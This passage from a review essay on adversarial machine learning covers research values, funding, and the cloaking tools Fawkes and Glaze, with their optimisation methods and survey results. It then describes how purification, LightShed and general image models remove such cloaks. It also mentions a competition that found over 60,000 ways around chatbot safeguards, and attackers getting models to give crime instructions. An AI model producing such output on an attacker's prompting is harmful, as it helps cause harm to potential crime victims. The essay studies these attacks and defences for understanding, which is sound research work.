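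The results come from one conference in one year. Albert and colleagues say that work on attacks for resistance comes almost entirely from outside the core of the field, for instance from security and privacy researchers, so a study of NeurIPS would miss most of the people who do it. Such a study can describe the views of researchers who stayed with the usual problems, but showing that these views caused their choice would require a comparison with researchers who chose differently.

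Despite these limits, the result is informative because public statements show what authors expect their colleagues to accept. In 2020, most authors evidently expected no objection to the claim that more robustness is better.

### Who pays for the research

Albert and colleagues also recorded who funded the 91 papers. Thirty-two had military funding, 60 had money from other parts of government and 28 had money from industry. Seven papers acknowledged academic fellowships and nine acknowledged non-profit or other funders. Two reported no outside funding and eight gave no information. The figures add up to more than 91 because many papers had several funders.

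Armed forces care about robustness because they expect enemies to try to deceive their systems. DARPA's programme to develop machine learning that cannot be deceived gave researchers a direct reason to work on defences. But the study does not compare the values in military-funded papers with those in the rest, so it cannot show that the money changed what anyone wrote. Nor does it give the military-funded share of other NeurIPS papers, so readers cannot tell whether 35 per cent is unusual. Albert and colleagues claim only that funding can shape a field's priorities, and they add that authors generally did not discuss how funding might affect the impact of their work.

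Industry may have more influence than its 28 papers suggest. Among the highly cited papers that *Automating Ambiguity* covers, the share with ties to companies nearly doubled in ten years, to 79 per cent. That figure counts authors' employers as well as their funders, and a paper by a company's own staff may list no industry grant.

### From statements to a checklist

The separate statement was compulsory for only a year. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) announced its replacement, a list of questions that authors answer about their own paper. NeurIPS (2021) presented the list as a continuation of the same effort, meant to help authors reflect more widely on responsible research. By 2025 it had 16 questions. The tenth asks whether the paper discusses both positive and negative impacts on society, and authors answer "yes", "no" or "not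 applicable" with a short reason.

The instructions for this question give surveillance as an example of a negative impact, and they ask authors to consider harms from technology that is "used as intended and functioning correctly", which would clearly include a robust camera that identifies protesters. But they also say that many papers will be foundational, and that authors need only point out harms to which their work leads directly. For example, someone who improves an image generator should mention deepfakes, but someone who finds a faster way to train any neural network need not. Most defences are also general methods, so their authors can answer "not applicable" without breaking the rules. The instructions list "providing defenses in addition to attacks" among the ways to reduce harm, without suggesting that a defence might cause harm.

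Nobody appears to have repeated the 2021 study with later adversarial papers. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) comes closest, but it identifies values from abstracts, where authors have little room to discuss harm. A few recent papers illustrate the purposes authors now give for their work, but they cannot show how common each purpose is.

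Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, developed a faster way to do a form of adversarial training. They answered "not applicable", saying there was "no immediate societal impact that deserves discussion". *Robust Critics* (2026), a defence for language models, answered "yes" and referred readers to the discussion of safety training in its introduction. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) trains driving software against simulated traffic designed to make it fail. Its checklist acknowledges that others could misuse the paper's method of generating dangerous traffic, but stresses that the work is defensive and takes place only in simulation.

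Researchers who develop attacks can also present them as a way to help defenders. *SDM* (2026) introduces an attack on image classifiers that succeeds more often than several standard ones, and its subtitle describes the attack as "A Powerful Tool for Evaluating Model Robustness". The description is fair, because researchers need strong attacks to measure how well a defence works.

Two papers from 2026 reduce the computation needed for robustness but reach opposite conclusions about what that means for society. One of them, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026), studies certificates, which guarantee that no perturbation up to a given size will change a model's answer. A common method runs the model about 2,000 times for each image. The paper's method needs 51 runs but allows a small, controlled rate of wrong approvals. On the work's social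 impact, the researchers answered "not applicable", on the grounds that it "improves the efficiency of existing safety tools".

Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, built an image classifier that resists many perturbations without expensive training on attacked examples. They expect it to help with medical imaging on cheap devices, but warn that it could also "lower the barrier for deploying robust models in surveillance". The same is true of certificates that take less computation, which a police force could use as easily as a hospital. If robust training is as expensive as Raff and colleagues estimate, the cost has so far kept some operators from using it, and both the classifier and the certificates would help remove that obstacle.

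The assumption that attackers are bad is better supported in work on chatbots. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists robustness as a priority because attackers can get models to produce, for example, instructions for committing a crime. It cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems in public use. A defence against such attacks protects possible victims of crime, who are neither the operator nor the user. But the tests by Pattison and colleagues showed that chatbots also refuse to help people evade unjust rules, so a defence could also block those requests.

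### What others do with vision research

Researchers may not foresee how others will use their work, so patents can show uses that researchers' own statements cannot. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Kalluri, Agnew and others used patents to trace how computer vision research leads to surveillance technology. The journalist Lindsay Clark reported in *The Register* that the number of papers linked to patents for technology capable of surveillance increased more than fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s. The group also closely read a smaller set of 100 papers and 100 patents that cited them, and found that roughly nine in ten of these papers and patents extracted data about people.

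The group also noticed that authors sometimes described people as "objects", which obscured what the research could do. According to LatestLY, Abeba Birhane, one of the study's leaders, told a news agency that the group had found "pervasive and normalised surveillance", although others assume that only a small part of the field is harmful.

The numbers do not quite establish that. Extracting data about people is a much broader category than surveillance, and includes cars detecting pedestrians to avoid hitting them. A patent shows that somebody thought an application was worth protecting, but not that anyone built it or used it on the public. The fivefold rise appears to be in the number of papers, and some of it would have happened because the field grew. Still, the study has an advantage over the study of impact statements, because a link between a paper and a patent does not depend on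 what researchers were willing to admit.

For adversarial research, the same count would probably give a much lower figure than 90 per cent. Researchers test many defences on CIFAR-10, which contains pictures of animals and vehicles but none of people, and the 91 papers from NeurIPS include work on regression and on estimating averages. The research could still do harm, because engineers can use a training method tested on pictures of frogs to make a face recogniser more difficult to fool. A better test would be to count how many of the patents that cite those 91 papers are for recognising people and how many are for driving or medicine.

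## Cloaks for photographs and artworks

A cloak is a perturbation that people add to their own pictures before publishing them. It is a mild form of poisoning, because a model trained on the pictures learns something false about one person or one artist. Cloaking requires no access to the model, so it is one of the few attacks that the people whose pictures are used can carry out themselves. The two best-known cloaking programs, Fawkes for photographs of faces and Glaze for artworks, come from the same laboratory at the University of Chicago.

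People can also paint or dress themselves to defeat cameras. In 2010 the artist Adam Harvey designed CV Dazzle, a style of make-up and hair that stops software from finding a face in a picture. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) describes face paint for people who want privacy at events such as legal protests. *Adversarial Camouflage* states that covering the face would be simpler and hide the wearer better, but that the paint is meant to make mass surveillance more expensive. Such camouflage is a form of evasion, so it works only while the person wears it, and everybody nearby can see it. Someone who has cloaked their photographs needs no disguise in front of a camera, because the software will give the wrong name if the cloak has worked.

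A visible watermark, such as a signature across a painting, tells people whose work it is, but a model can still learn the style from the rest of the picture. The makers of Glaze stress on their website that a cloak is neither a watermark nor a hidden message, and they compare it to ultraviolet light, which people cannot see. This comparison slightly overstates how invisible a cloak is, because a cloak changes pixels that people look at, and the makers admit that the changes are easier to see on flat colours and smooth backgrounds.

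A cloak is meant to leave a model working well enough to satisfy its operator. A recogniser trained on cloaked photographs should work normally for everyone except the person they show, and should even recognise the cloaked photographs themselves. Some researchers have instead poisoned pictures so that any model trained on them becomes less accurate, and Nightshade, another program from the Chicago laboratory, is also meant to damage models. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) rejected that approach for faces because an operator who notices bad data may look for a way around it.

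### How Fawkes misleads a face recogniser

A face recogniser contains a feature extractor, a network that turns a photograph into a list of numbers called features. Photographs of the same person produce more similar lists than photographs of different people. An operator can take a ready-made extractor and train only a small extra layer on top of it to match features to names.

Suppose the extractor produces only two numbers for each photograph. Alice's photographs have features near (1, 1), Bob's are near (3, 2), and those of Tom, who looks nothing like Alice, are near (9, 9). Alice cloaks her photographs so that they still look like her but have features near (8, 8). A company copies them from the web, and its recogniser learns to associate Alice with features around (8, 8). Later a street camera films her, and her uncloaked face produces (1, 1). That is 9.9 away from the features the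 recogniser has learned for Alice but only 2.2 away from Bob's, so it identifies her as Bob. Tom need not be in the company's data, because Alice's program used him only to decide in which direction to move her features.

To choose a Tom, Fawkes picks several people at random from a public collection of faces and averages each one's features. It measures how far each average lies from the nearest of the user's own photographs, then takes the person for whom that distance is greatest. It pairs every photograph of the user with a random photograph of this target and looks for the cloak *δ* that solves the following problem:

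minimise Dist(Φ(*x*ₜ), Φ(*x* ⊕ *δ*)), subject to |*δ*| < *ρ*

Here *x* is the user's photograph, *x*ₜ is the target's, and *x* ⊕ *δ* is the user's photograph with the cloak added. Φ is the feature extractor, so Φ(*x*ₜ) is the target's list of numbers, and Dist is the distance between two such lists. |*δ*| is the visible change, which Fawkes measures with an index that compares the structure of the original and cloaked photographs, and *ρ* is the limit on it. The program changes the user's photograph so that its features are as close as possible to the target's while the visible change stays within *ρ*.

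The program solves this by trial and improvement, making 1,000 small adjustments to each photograph in the original tests. The change can exceed the limit, but the program then adds a penalty, *λ* × max(|*δ*| − *ρ*, 0), to the distance it is trying to reduce. The penalty is zero within the limit and grows with the excess. A larger *λ* makes it grow faster, so the program is less likely to exceed the limit.

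Alice wants to move away from her own features, and it does not matter whose she ends up near. Shan and colleagues give two reasons for using a target rather than simply maximising the distance between Φ(*x*) and Φ(*x* ⊕ *δ*). A target speeds up the search, and it keeps the program from producing extreme features unlike those of any face, which an operator could easily spot. Each photograph also gets a different cloak, so an operator cannot find a common pattern and subtract it.

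### How well Fawkes worked

When the user and the operator used the same feature extractor, the recogniser misidentified every uncloaked photograph of the user, as long as the limit on visible change was above 0.005. The team chose 0.007, which they describe as barely detectable. In practice, a user cannot know which extractor an operator uses, and cloaks made for one extractor changed the features much less in another.

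The solution was to compute the cloaks on an extractor that had undergone adversarial training. Such an extractor resists small perturbations, so a cloak strong enough to change its output tends to change the output of other extractors too. With these "robust" cloaks, recognisers built on different extractors misidentified between 95 and 100 per cent of clean photographs. Adversarial training is a defence, but here it helped people who want to mislead a system, which is an exception to the rule that defence research benefits operators first.

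Shan and colleagues also tested three commercial services with 82 photographs of one member of the team. They uploaded 50 as training data and tested the services on the other 32, which were uncloaked. Ordinary cloaks protected all the test photographs from identification by Microsoft's service, but only 34 per cent from Amazon's and none from the Chinese service Face++. Robust cloaks protected all of them from all three services. The result is impressive because the team could not inspect how the services worked, but a test on a single face gives little evidence of how much protection varies from person to person.

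Fawkes works when the recogniser matches a person's real face to someone else. If the recogniser covers only a few people, there may be nobody whose features are closer to her real ones than those in her cloaked photographs. In one test, the cloaks succeeded 68 per cent of the time when the recogniser had two possible names and more than 99 per cent when it had over six. This limit doesn't matter against a company that collects millions of faces, but it might against a small shop that watches for a few known people.

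A more serious difficulty is that most people do not control most pictures of themselves. Friends, employers, newspapers and governments publish them too. When half of the photographs in the training data were uncloaked, Fawkes still succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time, but only with a decoy, a second online identity whose pictures have features like the user's real ones. The recogniser then labels the user's uncloaked face with the decoy's name. Few people would go to that trouble, and the team also recommends removing name tags from group photographs.

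Later results were much less favourable. Lagogiannis and colleagues tested whether three widely available recognisers would still match a photograph with a cloaked copy of itself. At Fawkes's strongest setting, they matched 99.7, 86.4 and 51.9 per cent of the pairs. This test is harsher than the original ones, because both pictures come from the same photograph and the cloak has to push the features past a fixed distance. In the 2020 tests, the cloak succeeded if somebody else was a closer match. But a search service that returns every face within a certain distance works more like the harsher test, so Fawkes might stop it from ranking the right person first and still leave that person on the list.

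### An illustrator's question

Glaze began with a request from Kim Van Deun, a Belgian fantasy illustrator who had found Fawkes while looking for a way to protect the photographs of herself on her website. According to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025), she wrote to its makers in 2022 to ask whether it could protect her art too. Fawkes could not, but she told them about an online meeting the Concept Art Association was holding for artists worried about image generators, and Ben Zhao, who leads the laboratory with Heather Zheng, joined it.

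At the meeting Greg Rutkowski, who paints for fantasy games, said that a search for his name now brought up AI-generated imitations. Zhao spoke first in the question period and offered several ideas, including a tool to measure how much of an artist's work had gone into a model, so that the artist could claim a share of the profits. The host, the artist Karla Ortiz, wanted something more fun that would make a model produce bananas whenever someone put her name into a prompt.

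The magazine dates this first contact to about June 2022, but Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) write in *Glaze* that artists approached them in September. The researchers released the program in March 2023, after Ortiz had given them her entire catalogue to test it on.

The story fits the suspicion that researchers overlook tools of this kind because nobody asks for them. It also makes the role of military funding harder to characterise. Glaze's acknowledgements list GARD, DARPA's programme to defend AI against deception, so GARD money helped pay for a tool designed to deceive models.

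### How Glaze hides a style

To carry out style mimicry, a "mimic" (the Glaze team's term) downloads a free image generator such as Stable Diffusion and as few as 20 of an artist's works. The mimic then fine-tunes the generator (continues its training) on those works and on captions that contain the artist's name. This takes under 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. A prompt with the artist's name then produces new pictures in the artist's style.

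Fawkes fails against image generators because they keep different information from face recognisers. A face recogniser only has to identify the person in a picture, so nearly everything in its features concerns identity. An image generator has to rebuild the whole picture, so its features also record objects, positions, colours and brushwork. A cloak that alters all these features at once uses up the permitted change on details that do not matter to the artist's style, such as where a tree stands. Shan and colleagues found that Fawkes and a similar program, LowKey, gave artists little protection even when the cloaks were plainly visible.

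They therefore needed to change the features that carry style and leave the others alone, but nobody can say exactly which features those are. Style may be mostly colour in an impressionist painting and mostly shape in a cubist one. They got around the problem by having an image generator redraw each work in another style:

1. Glaze compares the artist's works with those of many other artists in a public collection. It sets aside the styles that are very close or very far away, keeping those between the 50th and 75th percentile of distance, and picks one of them at random as the target style *T*.
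2. A style-transfer model, Ω, redraws the artist's work *x* in that style. The result, Ω(*x*, *T*), shows the same subject in the same arrangement.
3. Glaze computes a cloak *δ* that gives the original work features like those of the redrawn one.

The last step is again an optimisation problem:

minimise Dist(Φ(*x* + *δ*), Φ(Ω(*x*, *T*))), subject to |*δ*| < *p*

Φ is now the feature extractor of an image generator, and *p* is the limit on visible change, which Glaze measures with a neural network that estimates how different two pictures look to people. The problem has the same form as Fawkes's, except that the target is a redrawn version of the same picture instead of a picture of somebody else. For example, if the original is a realistic charcoal portrait and the target style is abstract painting, both versions show the same face in the same place. Most of the difference between their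 features therefore comes from style, so the cloak mainly changes the features that represent style.

The artist publishes the cloaked portrait, which still looks like charcoal to people. A mimic who fine-tunes a generator on such works teaches it to connect the artist's name with something between charcoal realism and abstract painting. Even a partial shift can be useful, because a generator can produce any blend of styles, and a realistic portrait with a few stray abstract strokes is already a poor imitation. A weak cloak may make no difference against a face recogniser, which gives either the right name or a wrong one.

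### The artists who judged it

Shan and colleagues tested the cloaks by mimicking artists themselves. Four working artists gave them 26 to 34 unpublished pieces each, and the researchers took 30 pieces by each of 195 historical artists, such as Monet and van Gogh, from an online collection. For each artist, they fine-tuned a generator on 80 per cent of the pieces, once with cloaks on them and once without. They then wrote captions for the remaining pieces and had the generator produce five pictures from each caption.

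The team surveyed artists because no formula can determine whether a picture is in somebody's style. The first survey reached 1,156 artists through professional networks, and 151 answered a longer follow-up. Each judge saw four original works by an artist next to four imitations and rated how successful the protection was on a five-point scale. At least ten people judged each attempt at mimicry, and the team reported the share who chose "successful" or "very successful".

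For the four working artists, that share was 94.3 per cent with Glaze and 4.6 per cent without it. For the historical artists, it was 93.3 per cent with Glaze and 4.2 per cent without it. An automatic check that sorted the imitations into genres gave similar results. Glaze also worked against a commercial mimicry service whose methods the team did not know, where 92.5 per cent of ratings were favourable for the working artists.

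The judges had reason to want the tool to work, and the question told them that there was a protection to assess. They evidently did not approve of everything, since they almost never called the protection successful when Stable Diffusion imitated unprotected art. A less obvious weakness is that the rating counts every bad imitation as a success for Glaze, whatever the cause. When the team tried an inferior generator, DALL·E-mega, about 30 per cent of ratings called the protection successful although none had been applied. This hardly affects the main result, because Stable Diffusion's unprotected imitations were good. It matters more in the tests where the mimic tried to remove the cloaks with noise or compression. Favourable ratings stayed above 85 per cent there, but partly because the treatment spoiled the pictures, which a gentler method would not do.

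The survey also measured how much visible change artists would accept. At the standard limit of 0.05, more than 92 per cent were willing to post the cloaked version on their own website. At 0.2, where anyone can see the cloak, almost a third were still willing to post it. Over 80 per cent already used watermarks or low-resolution copies, which spoil a picture more than a faint cloak does.

Artists who have been online for years are harder to protect because, as the team admits, a mimic can use their uncloaked works from before Glaze came out. When only a quarter of the works in the mimic's collection had cloaks, 87.2 per cent of ratings were still favourable. More than 40 per cent of the artists with work online expected to add over a quarter of their present total each year. If an artist with 100 works online adds 25 cloaked ones in a year, a fifth of the total has cloaks, slightly less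 than the quarter the team tested. Glaze also does little to protect a style that the generator had already learned, such as van Gogh's or that of a popular kind of anime.

### Protecting photographs from editing, and voices from cloning

Generators such as Stable Diffusion have an encoder, which compresses a picture into features, and a denoiser, which learns to turn random noise into the features of a new picture. PhotoGuard (2023) disrupts the encoder. It is meant for people who fear that someone will use a generator to edit their photograph, perhaps to show them in a place they never were. Shan and colleagues write that PhotoGuard tries to shrink all of the picture's features at once, which leaves the generator little to edit. They expect it to fail against style mimicry because it does not concentrate on style. Anti-DreamBooth (2023) interferes with the training of the denoiser. DreamBooth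 fine-tunes a generator on a few photographs of one person so that it can make new pictures of them, and Anti-DreamBooth perturbs those photographs so that the new pictures come out distorted. AntiFake (2023), from Washington University in St. Louis, does something similar for recorded speech. It disrupts the speaker encoder, the part of a voice-cloning system that summarises how a person sounds, so that the clone sounds like someone else.

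PhotoGuard and AntiFake target models that have already been trained, so strictly speaking they are evasion tools. But their users, like people who use cloaks, publish a picture or recording once and cannot change the copies others have already made. Chicago magazine reports that dancers, composers, voice actors and writers have also asked Zhao for a tool like Glaze for their own work.

### Who uses cloaks

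Glaze's makers counted more than 740,000 downloads by June 2023, three months after its release, and the total had passed 5 million by March 2025. In November 2026 the project's home page, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, listed version 2.2 as the latest but gave no newer count. Version 2.0 made the cloaks less visible on flat colours, and the team released version 2.1 in response to a new attack. Since August 2023 artists have also had access to WebGlaze, a free, invitation-only service that does the computing on rented machines. The team built it after learning that many artists work on tablets or phones and few own a powerful computer.

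The clearest figures on use come from *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 203 artists, about two thirds of them professionals. Of these, 169 had acted in response to AI-generated art, and 71 per cent of that group, or about 120 artists, used Glaze. That is 59 per cent of everyone surveyed. Others posted less, posted at lower resolution or moved to websites that promised better protection.

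These figures probably overstate how common Glaze is among artists. Liu and colleagues found participants through artists' own networks, where news of such a tool spreads quickly, and two of the team, Zhao and Shawn Shan, had made Glaze. More of the artists surveyed had used Glaze than had heard of robots.txt (only 41 per cent), the standard file that website owners use to ask crawlers (programs that copy web pages) to stay away. Most of the companies that host artists' websites do not let them edit this file. Artists can use Glaze without the cooperation of the host or the AI company, which may explain much of its appeal.

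Glaze and Nightshade seem to have little competition, judging by Reddit discussions. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 931,640 posts from 25 communities, written between November 2022 and June 2026, for concrete actions against AI. They counted 446 mentions of Glaze and 465 of Nightshade, but only 20 of Mist, a similar tool, and five of PhotoGuard. Most posts about such tools only discussed them. In communities that support AI, 14 of 63 posts were critical, and six of those expressed doubt that the tools worked. None objected to their use in principle, and two said that artists were free to use them.

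Cloaks for faces have been less successful with the public. Lagogiannis and colleagues suggest that few people use tools like Fawkes regularly because the tools leave visible traces on pictures in which people want to look good. They tried making the change obvious and attractive instead, with filters that imitate Instagram's and also disrupt face recognition. In two rounds, each with 315 participants, they asked people to rate how acceptable a filtered or cloaked photograph was next to the original. A black-and-white filter called Moon scored highest of the protective methods even though it changed the picture most, while LowKey, which changed it least, was among the lowest.

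The result casts doubt on the need for the tight limit that Fawkes and Glaze both place on visible change, at least for snapshots. However, the study used a version of the filters designed against a single recogniser. Two other recognisers could still match 99.6 and 87.4 per cent of photographs altered with that version of the Moon filter to the originals. A stronger version brought both figures below 10 per cent, but nobody rated its appearance.

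### What downloads leave out

The number of downloads shows that people want protection, but it doesn't measure how much protection they have. One artist may download every new version, and another may never run the program. Shan and colleagues mention an estimate of hundreds of thousands of independent artists in the world. If that is roughly right, many of the 5 million downloads must be repeats or come from people who are not independent artists. The count can also understate use, because it leaves out WebGlaze, which requires no download.

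Even an exact count of users would not show how many people cloaks have protected, because a cloak protects someone only if a mimic tries to copy them, uses enough cloaked works and fails. No one keeps a record of such failures. Cloaks can also stop working after the artist has published the cloaked work. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) showed that methods as simple as enlarging the image could get past the popular tools, and the University of Cambridge has publicised further weaknesses in Glaze and Nightshade. Millions of downloads could therefore mean that many people are relying on a tool that does not work.

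A better measure might be what artists would do without a cloak. In the first Glaze survey, over 95 per cent of artists posted their work online, and 53 per cent of those had reduced or removed it, or expected to. More than half of that group thought this would seriously hurt their careers, since commissions come from people who have seen the work. An artist who trusts Glaze can keep posting, which is a benefit even if nobody tries to mimic their work. But if that trust is misplaced, the artist is worse off, because they have published work they would otherwise have kept back.

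Some artists have stopped posting their work online anyway. One of the 15 queer US artists in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (Taylor, Mire and colleagues, 2026) says they now show their art only in person. This artist, who makes textiles, ceramics and prints, does not believe that companies would respect an opt-out request. Another participant had seen fan fiction writers ask at the top of their stories that nobody use the work for AI, but doubted that the request would stop anyone.

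The study does not report that any of the 15 participants used Glaze. Several wrote stories, crocheted or made games, which Glaze does not help with, and only one made a living mainly from art. The interviews also took place in spring 2024, so they describe an earlier stage than the publication date suggests. One participant found the idea of poisoned training data artistically appealing because it might make image generators produce something unexpected.

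Professional artists have worries besides mimicry. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 of them between October 2025 and January 2026. Ninety-nine per cent disliked generative AI and 85 per cent never used it in their work. Fifty-four per cent said it had reduced their income, and 61 per cent reported disruption to their employment or business. The researchers acknowledge that people with strong feelings were more likely to respond, so the percentages may be too high for the profession as a whole.

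Few of the problems these artists described in their own words involved someone copying their personal style. They wrote of bosses who pressed them to use AI, clients who sent generated pictures to work from, and strangers who accused them of using AI themselves. One art director had lost their job. Jiang and colleagues note that researchers still know little about how artists use tools like Glaze, but the purpose of these tools limits what they can do for artists. An employer who replaces an illustrator with a generator usually wants cheap pictures in some acceptable style, and the generator can learn such a style from other people's work, however well the illustrator has cloaked their own.

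## Whether a cloak that can be removed still protects

Researchers disagree about whether cloaks work, partly because they mean different things by the word. A cloak could stop everyone who tries to copy a face or a style. It could make copying slower, costlier or worse, so that fewer people manage it. Or it could change what companies do, for example by leading them to leave cloaked pictures out of their training data. A tool that fails to stop every copier may still be worth having for the other effects, which is roughly what the makers of Glaze say about theirs. ("Copier" covers anyone who uses a picture to train or steer a model against the wishes of the person who published it, whether a face-search company or a lone mimic.)

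### The second-mover argument

The main argument against cloaks would apply even to a much better cloak than Fawkes or Glaze:

1. Anyone can save a picture once it is online, and the person who published it cannot alter the saved copy.
2. The copier chooses a method after getting the picture, and can wait years before choosing.
3. To stop every copier, the cloak must therefore withstand all the methods that become available in that time.
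4. Nobody can test a cloak against a method that does not exist yet.
5. So nobody can promise that a cloak will stop every copier.

The copier has what researchers call a second-mover advantage. Replacing the picture with a better-protected version does not help if an internet archive or the copier already has the old one. Someone who wears face paint in front of a camera moves second instead, because the operator has already chosen a recogniser and the wearer can adapt to it.

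The premises are hard to dispute, but the conclusion is only that a cloak can't guarantee protection. It leaves open how many people who copy a picture will wait for a way to remove the cloak, and how much a delay helps the person in the picture.

### Waiting for a better face recogniser

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, made this argument about faces and tested it on Fawkes and LowKey. They used more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. In each test, they treated one celebrity as the user and cloaked all of that person's photographs in the training data. The recogniser then had to name the person in uncloaked photographs. They repeated each test with 20 different celebrities. A standard recogniser misidentified the users 55 to 77 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for people without cloaks.

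An operator who knows about the cloaks can adapt to them. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran the cloaking programs on public photographs and trained a recogniser to treat the cloaked and uncloaked pictures of each person alike. It then made no more mistakes about cloak users than about anyone else. A separate detector found 99.8 per cent of the cloaked pictures, and 99.8 per cent of the pictures it flagged were cloaked. An operator needs only a copy of the cloaking program to do this, and its makers have to release it to the public for ordinary people to use it. The team suggested that a cloak with a secret random element for each user might prevent such training, but nobody had designed one.

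An operator who has never heard of cloaks can also defeat them by upgrading to a newer recogniser. The original Fawkes fooled only the recogniser that its makers had designed it against. They released a stronger version in April 2021, but it failed against MagFace, a recogniser published the month before. LowKey fooled MagFace but failed against a recogniser that the team built from CLIP, a general image model that OpenAI had released in the same month as LowKey. The CLIP recogniser was slightly less accurate on ordinary photographs, which might make operators hesitate to switch. The team therefore ran MagFace first and used the CLIP recogniser only when MagFace was unsure, which happened with fewer than 2 per cent of ordinary photographs. The combination was at least as accurate as MagFace alone and still resisted the cloaks.

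Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that there will be no arms race between cloaks and recognisers. A better cloak protects only new photographs, and an operator can ignore those and use the old ones. One recogniser was normally fooled every time by a stronger cloak, but when half of a user's photographs had the original Fawkes cloak and half had the stronger one, it was wrong only 6 per cent of the time. A single uncloaked photograph could also greatly weaken the protection, and most people had some online before Fawkes existed. The team recommends legislation instead.

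A cloak that can later be removed gives faces little lasting protection, because a recogniser trained on pictures of someone at 20 can still identify them at 30. It may still save an artist two years of commissions if it works for that long, even though a mimic could copy the same pictures afterwards.

### Copying cloaked art

Hönig and colleagues tested whether cloaks still protect artists' work after attempts to remove them. They used Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth at their strongest settings to cloak works by five historical and five contemporary artists. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 18 cloaked works by each artist, once with the cloaks intact and once after each of four purification methods, which process an image to remove a protective perturbation. The simplest method added random noise. Two others used an image model to clean or enlarge the picture, and the last, more elaborate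 method used the image generator's internals.

The team judged the results by asking paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to compare pairs of pictures. In each pair, one picture came from a generator trained on cloaked art and the other from one trained on the same artist's unprotected art. Five workers judged each pair, answering separate questions about style and quality. The score is the share of judgements that favoured the picture from cloaked art. A score of 50 per cent means the cloak made no difference that people could detect, and a perfect cloak would score about zero.

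With the best single purification method, which enlarges the picture after adding noise, the median score across artists was above 40 per cent for all three tools. Contemporary artists were no better protected than historical ones (43.5 and 42.2 per cent). When the team picked the best of the four methods for each picture, the results for most artists were as good as copies of unprotected art. This comparison favours the mimic, who gets four attempts against one, but a real mimic can also try several methods and keep the best picture.

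More worrying, the score for Glaze was already about 30 per cent without any purification, whereas Hönig and colleagues calculate that Glaze's original tests implied at most 10 per cent. The cause appears to be a slightly different, widely available fine-tuning program, which a mimic who had never heard of Glaze might well have used. A method that weakens a cloak therefore need not be developed after it, and the team points out that most of its purification tools are older than the cloaks.

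The judges compared each copy with another imitation, so a score of 50 per cent does not mean that the copy is good. For some artists, the generator copied the style badly even from unprotected work. The judges were not artists, although Hönig and colleagues had tried to recruit some. Most were reluctant to join a study that would show the limits of tools they relied on. The researchers argue that lay judges resemble the people who buy art. That is fair for an illustrator's customers, but perhaps less so for an art director.

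### Why purification works

A cloak has to leave the picture looking the same to people, so all of the visible style remains. The cloak depends on the model processing the picture differently from a person, and purification reduces that difference. A model trained on millions of ordinary pictures redraws the cloaked one, keeping the parts that are easy to make out and filling in the rest with what such pictures usually contain. Because the cloak is a faint, unusual pattern, most of it is lost.

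Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Purify Once, Edit Freely* that a cloak is easier to remove with a model other than the one it was designed to fool. An image generator that the perturbation does not fool can produce a clean copy, which someone copying the picture can then use in any other model. The consequences are smaller in an attack on an image classifier, where a perturbation designed for another model can at worst fail to fool it. Zhao and colleagues tested purification in 2,100 editing tasks on pictures with six kinds of protection, including PhotoGuard and Mist. After purification, a standard measure of the distance between edits of protected and unprotected pictures fell by 50 to 70 per cent.

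A copier can also learn what a particular cloak looks like. For *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) made examples with the public cloaking programs, trained a model on them to recognise the added pattern, and then subtracted the pattern from other pictures. LightShed detected 99.98 per cent of the pictures treated with Nightshade, with no false alarms on clean ones. The team reports that it also works against Glaze. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had done much the same with faces four years earlier, so the makers of public cloaking tools should expect this kind of attack.

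By 2026 a copier no longer needed a specialised program to remove the protection. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, gave protected pictures to general image models and asked them in plain words to remove the noise. They report success in eight case studies covering six schemes, with newer, larger models generally doing better. For example, a program called UnGANable had completely prevented an image model from reproducing the faces in a set of pictures. After the cleaning, the model reproduced 77.8 per cent of them correctly, compared with 63 per cent after simple blurring.

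This is weaker evidence about cloaks than the number of schemes suggests. Only two of the six schemes, UnGANable and Mist, are meant to stop a model from using a picture. The other four are hidden marks for tracing a picture or showing that it is AI-generated. In one test of Mist, van Gogh was among an automatic classifier's top three matches for 74.6 per cent of the imitations of his style after cleaning, up from 1.3 per cent before, but he was the top match for only 4.1 per cent. In another test, people judged generated pictures of cats. They showed no significant preference for results from unprotected pictures over results from pictures with Mist still in place, so there may have been little protection to remove. They usually rated results from pictures cleaned by LightShed below those from unprotected pictures, which does count against LightShed.

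Pleimling and colleagues also tried to design protections that would survive cleaning, by including the cleaning step when computing them. For UnGANable, cleaning still succeeded on 83 per cent of 17 pictures. For SIREN, a mark for tracing pictures used in training, the detection rate still fell from 99 per cent to zero. These two failures show that the task is hard but don't prove it impossible. A watermark called VINE, which spreads its changes over broad areas instead of fine detail, remained detectable in 87.8 per cent of pictures after cleaning. When the team then cropped 0.7 per cent of the picture at the edges, the rate fell to 6.6 per cent. Pleimling and colleagues still consider the idea behind VINE promising, because its weakness at the edges looks fixable.

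### Cloaks that claim to survive

Several newer cloaks are designed to withstand purification. In *StyleGuard*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) computed the perturbation against a set of purifying and upscaling models, aiming to make these models strengthen it instead of removing it. They report that the cloak withstands the method that worked best for Hönig and colleagues, as well as purifiers not used in its design. *BlurGuard* (2025) reports better worst-case protection against AI-powered editing than rival methods.

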